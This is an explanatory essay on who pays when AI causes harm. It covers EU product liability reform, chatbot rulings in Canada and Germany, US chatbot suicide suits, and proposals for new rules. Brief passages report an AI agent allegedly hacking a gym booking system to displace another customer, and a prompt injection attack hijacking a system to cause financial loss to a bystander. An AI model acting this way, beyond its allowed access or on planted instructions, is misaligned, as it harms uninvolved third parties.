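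If the supermarket bought its cleaning robot in 2025, the shopper's claim against the manufacturer falls under the old rules even if the accident happens in 2030. She would not have the new rights to evidence or the new presumptions. An identical robot that reached the market in January 2027 would fall under the new rules.

Apps are less straightforward because companies constantly revise them. An ordinary update does not make an old app a new product, but a substantial modification does, including one that results from an AI system's continuous learning. If a developer added AI dosage advice in 2027 to a 2025 app that only reminded people to take their pills, the new rules would probably apply to the modified app.

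EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Around August 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and Januschewsky gives 27 October as the date of publication. At least four countries had therefore adopted laws by early December, and others with advanced drafts, such as Slovakia and the Netherlands, may have too. Austria published a draft in October, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

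The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The patient can rely on Germany's new law. In a country without one, a court would have to apply the existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. He might then have to seek any remaining compensation from the state for failing to act on time.

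Unlike the withdrawn directive, the revised one generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so national laws should eventually be very similar. But Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show that a claim is excessively difficult to prove, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

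## Who should pay: the gaps between developers, deployers and users

Jarovsky does not appear to have said publicly who should pay when AI causes harm. She also does not seem to have taken a public position on the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, AI companies' terms of service, or legal personhood for AI. She may have done so for paying subscribers. Around the end of 2024 she published editions titled "Legal Challenges of AI Agents" and "Unpredictable AI: Legal Implications". In a paid edition from spring 2026, listed on Reletter, she interviewed two researchers about governing AI companions, the chatbots people treat as friends or partners.

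Jarovsky's public writing supplies some premises for an argument about who should pay, including that AI harms people who never chose to use it. In *Scarlett Johansson vs deepfakes*, from late 2023, she described an app's advertisement that used images of the actress and an AI imitation of her voice. She warned that cheap, convincing fakes could lead to scams, intimate images made without consent and real-world violence.

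Jarovsky argued that a competent person has to check what AI produces. If a chatbot negotiated a contract, a lawyer would have to check every change and keep adjusting the system to curb "negligence, errors, biases, and bugs". She thought the lawyer would probably save time by negotiating in person. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but the lawyer still has to defend the contract. She also wants elected authorities to set the rules for AI, and warned in March 2026 that inaction could cause irreversible harm.

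If checking the chatbot's output is the lawyer's job, a lawyer who skips it is careless and should compensate the client. But a company that sells its chatbot as a replacement for lawyers has encouraged the client to go without that check, so the company is the better target for a claim. Jarovsky also advised readers to assume that online images may be fake until proven otherwise. This is sensible advice, but as a legal rule it would leave the loss with whoever believed the fake.

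### What product liability leaves out

On Newsletterly, Jarovsky lists bias, privacy invasion, impersonation and scams among the dangers of AI, but she does not discuss whether the law compensates people for them. The revised Product Liability Directive mostly provides no compensation for them. According to its recitals, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (lost money without injury or property damage) do not trigger liability by themselves.

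Other laws cover some of this. Equality law gives the rejected job applicant a claim against the employer. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss when their personal data is misused. The claimant has to prove the breach and the harm it caused, but the company then has to prove that it was not responsible.

Pure economic loss is harder to recover. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after the trip, though the airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026) recounts. The revised directive would not have compensated Moffatt, because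 it does not cover purely financial loss.

In Europe a passenger like Moffatt could probably rely on his contract with the airline. Without a contract, a person's claim depends much more on where the loss happens. France's general fault rule covers financial loss caused by carelessness. Germany's main negligence provision protects health, property and certain other rights, but doesn't cover purely financial loss. If an AI system wrongly reports that a French plumber and a German plumber have gone bankrupt, and both lose customers, the German may have to find a more specific rule to sue under.

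A bakery that throws away a week's bread because of a faulty AI sales forecast cannot use the revised directive either, because it is a business. It has to rely on its contract with the software company.

The remaining gap concerns deployers. Suppose a school uses translation software that works well for letters to parents but comes with a clear warning against medical use. A teacher uses it anyway to translate a child's allergy instructions, the translation leaves out a word, and the child ends up in hospital. The Product Liability Directive covers this kind of injury, but the software may not be defective. The parents would then have to prove under national law that the school was careless. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims, and companies could have relied on it too.

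Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should pay when an HR professional supervises a discriminatory system: the developer, the company that bought it or the professional. Using an economic model, De Chiara, Manna and Singh find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. An employer can monitor a system by comparing the scores it gives men and women, and liability gives the employer a reason to do so. A small shop that rents a chatbot can do much less monitoring. But the model is about reducing harm at the lowest cost, and a victim also needs a defendant she can identify and reach. That will often be the shop.

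### When a chatbot makes a false statement

According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany recently held a medical practice liable for misleading claims its website chatbot had made to consumers, rejecting the practice's defence that the chatbot was a third party. The law firm treats this decision and the Air Canada case as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to other text on a company's website.

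In June 2026 a regional court in Munich reached a similar result against Google. For some searches, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reports that the system had confused them with other companies and made connections that were not in any of the linked sources. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction.

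The court also rejected the argument that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, relates the ruling to an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company carries its callers' words without being responsible for them, whereas a newspaper chooses what it prints. Google's list of links arguably falls in between, but Google wrote the summary itself.

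The Munich ruling helps businesses that the revised directive does not cover. However, the injunction only stops Google from repeating the claims. To recover lost sales, the publishers would have to prove how many customers the summaries had driven away. And because Google both developed and ran the system, the court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer.

DLA Piper is probably right about statements, but these cases were unusually easy to prove. Anyone could read the chatbot's answer, and giving a false answer was the wrongful act, so nobody had to explain how the system had produced it. By contrast, the job applicant never sees her score, and the shopper in the supermarket has to explain a movement rather than a statement.

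### Terms of service

If a medical practice has to pay for its chatbot's mistake, it may try to recover the money from the software's supplier, but its contract may prevent this. AI companies usually provide their services "as is", without warranties, and cap their liability. The AI Downside gives the example of Anthropic, whose cap depends partly on the fees a user has paid. Tschider, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that limits like these distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause.

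Such terms bind only those who accept them, and the Munich publishers did not accept any by appearing in a search result. Consumers who accept them can ask an EU court to strike out unfair terms, and no term can exclude a claim under the revised directive. Small businesses have weaker protection, so they may have to compensate their customers in full for an error they could not have foreseen and recover only a few months' fees from the developer.

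Companies can also use their terms of use to shift blame, as OpenAI has done in the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) sets out their allegation that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions in the last hours of his life. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, citing terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited use for self-harm. Tiffany Brown, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, argues on the podcast Margin of Thought with Priten that disclaimers do not relieve AI companies of responsibility. Her argument is stronger than OpenAI's, because the company could foresee that many teenagers would ignore its terms, and a suicidal teenager is among the users most in need of a safe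 design.

### The American chatbot suits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case, against Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character allegedly encouraged him to. She argued that the companies should be strictly liable for failing to prevent foreseeable harm to children. No jury reached a verdict in the case.

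Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead, as ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports. She declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

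The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling therefore shows that such a claim can get past the first stage, but not that the chatbot was defective or caused Setzer's death.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more suits had followed by June 2026, including one by Florida against OpenAI, and that courts had declined to protect chatbots under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights that draw on a "historic paper trail". American claimants can usually demand a company's internal documents before trial, while most European courts allow much less.

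None of the gaps described above would apply to Garcia's claim in the EU, because it concerns a death. But it is still unsettled whether a chatbot's words can be a defect.

### Agents and the autonomy defence

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, chooses its own methods. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user may never have imagined that the agent would do this, the developer did not choose the target, and the gym had only run a website with a security weakness.

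In 2026 some AI agents also harmed outside companies while developers were testing them. The revised directive would not help those companies, and they have no contract with the developer. In most of Europe they would therefore have to prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A court might ask why an agent under test had access to the open internet, what limits the developer had set and how quickly anyone noticed.

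Axios says the main dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. The case for strict liability is strongest during testing, because the developer decides when to run the test and gains from the results, while the outside company does not know about the test. Many legal systems already impose strict liability for blasting with explosives for similar reasons. The outside company's own poor security could still reduce the damages it recovers.

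California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, and the victim must still prove the claim.

A more radical proposal would make the agent itself legally responsible. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for limited legal personhood because nobody can satisfactorily attribute some AI actions to developers, operators or users. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an American think tank, warns that personhood could insulate AI companies from liability. Since an agent owns nothing, lawmakers would have to require it to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the company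 to do so.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds neither the practical nor the moral reasons for AI personhood sufficient yet. Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarises, show why personhood may be unnecessary. They separate an AI system's legal status from who answers for its conduct, so a court could hold a company responsible for an agent's actions without treating the agent as a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have already passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person.

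### Whether existing law is enough

Many opponents of new liability rules still want the existing ones to apply to AI companies. During the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, the policy writer Dean Ball noticed widespread confusion about liability. He explains in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) that existing law already allows claims against AI companies.

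Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI resembles earlier technologies and that traditional doctrines still work, such as employers' liability for their employees' conduct and market share liability. Market share liability divides the cost among manufacturers by their sales when a victim cannot tell whose product caused the harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch (2025) concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* that even AI agents, which seem most likely to strain the old rules, do not require fundamental legal change.

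*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, recommends regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Governments would first enforce existing law, then adjust it where the evidence showed a need. The firm fears that founders will not build general-purpose tools if they face crippling penalties for what others do with them.

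The argument for punishing only harmful use is persuasive when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, because the fraudster is mainly to blame and the developer cannot easily tell a dishonest sales letter from an honest one. It is much less persuasive in the Munich case, where people typed ordinary searches and Google's system produced the false claims itself. Such a law would have left the publishers without a remedy, because there was no harmful use to punish.

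Ball sees a similar problem. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of the AI they use. His example is a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The hijacked system then causes financial harm to an uninvolved third party, which the user could not have foreseen.

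Contracts can divide such costs between developers and users, but a reader replying on Hyperdimensional points out that an injured bystander has no contract. The reader adds that the terms anyone would accept depend on who would pay without a contract. If the law left the loss with the bystander even when the developer was careless, the developer would have little reason to offer better terms.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a broader case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. A regulator has to know about a danger before it can write a rule, but a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers nobody has identified. This works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, unless the company has to carry insurance.

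MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes a narrower test, under which a company is liable when its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. This answers part of a16z's objection, since developers would not have to pay for every bad outcome. But courts hold a pharmacist to a higher standard than a friend who knows about medicines. A general-purpose chatbot can sound like either, so courts would have to decide which human to compare it with.

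Lior and Herbosch are largely right that courts do not need new concepts. A judge who knows what an AI system did, and what the company knew about it, can usually apply the existing ones. But many claimants will never be able to prove those facts, because they cannot obtain the records or afford an expert to interpret them.

### Proposals for new rules

Jarovsky's known proposals concern regulation. In May 2026 she interviewed the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa about Ajunwa's plan for a federal AI commission in the United States. The interview does not show that Jarovsky supports the plan, and the commission might not compensate anyone.

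Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Marques da Silva in March 2025 that a specific directive on liability would be the best way forward. He called it "light legislation that can create a common minimum standard" and thought changing product liability law instead could be complicated. He was still calling for new EU rules in 2026.

Others want to start with chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* proposes a binding duty on providers to anticipate, prevent and answer for foreseeable harm. It also proposes reviving the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots, and classifying generative models as very large search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That classification would lead to audits and could help victims directly, because the Act lets users seek compensation when a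 company harms them by breaching its duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) likewise argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and calls for a statutory duty of care in the United States.

Bringing back the old directive unchanged would do little for people harmed by chatbots or a company harmed by an AI agent being tested, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. Benifei's light directive could fix this by extending the revised Product Liability Directive's disclosure procedure to claims that someone was careless in making or using AI. National governments would not need to create a new procedure, since they already have to write this one into their law for defective products.
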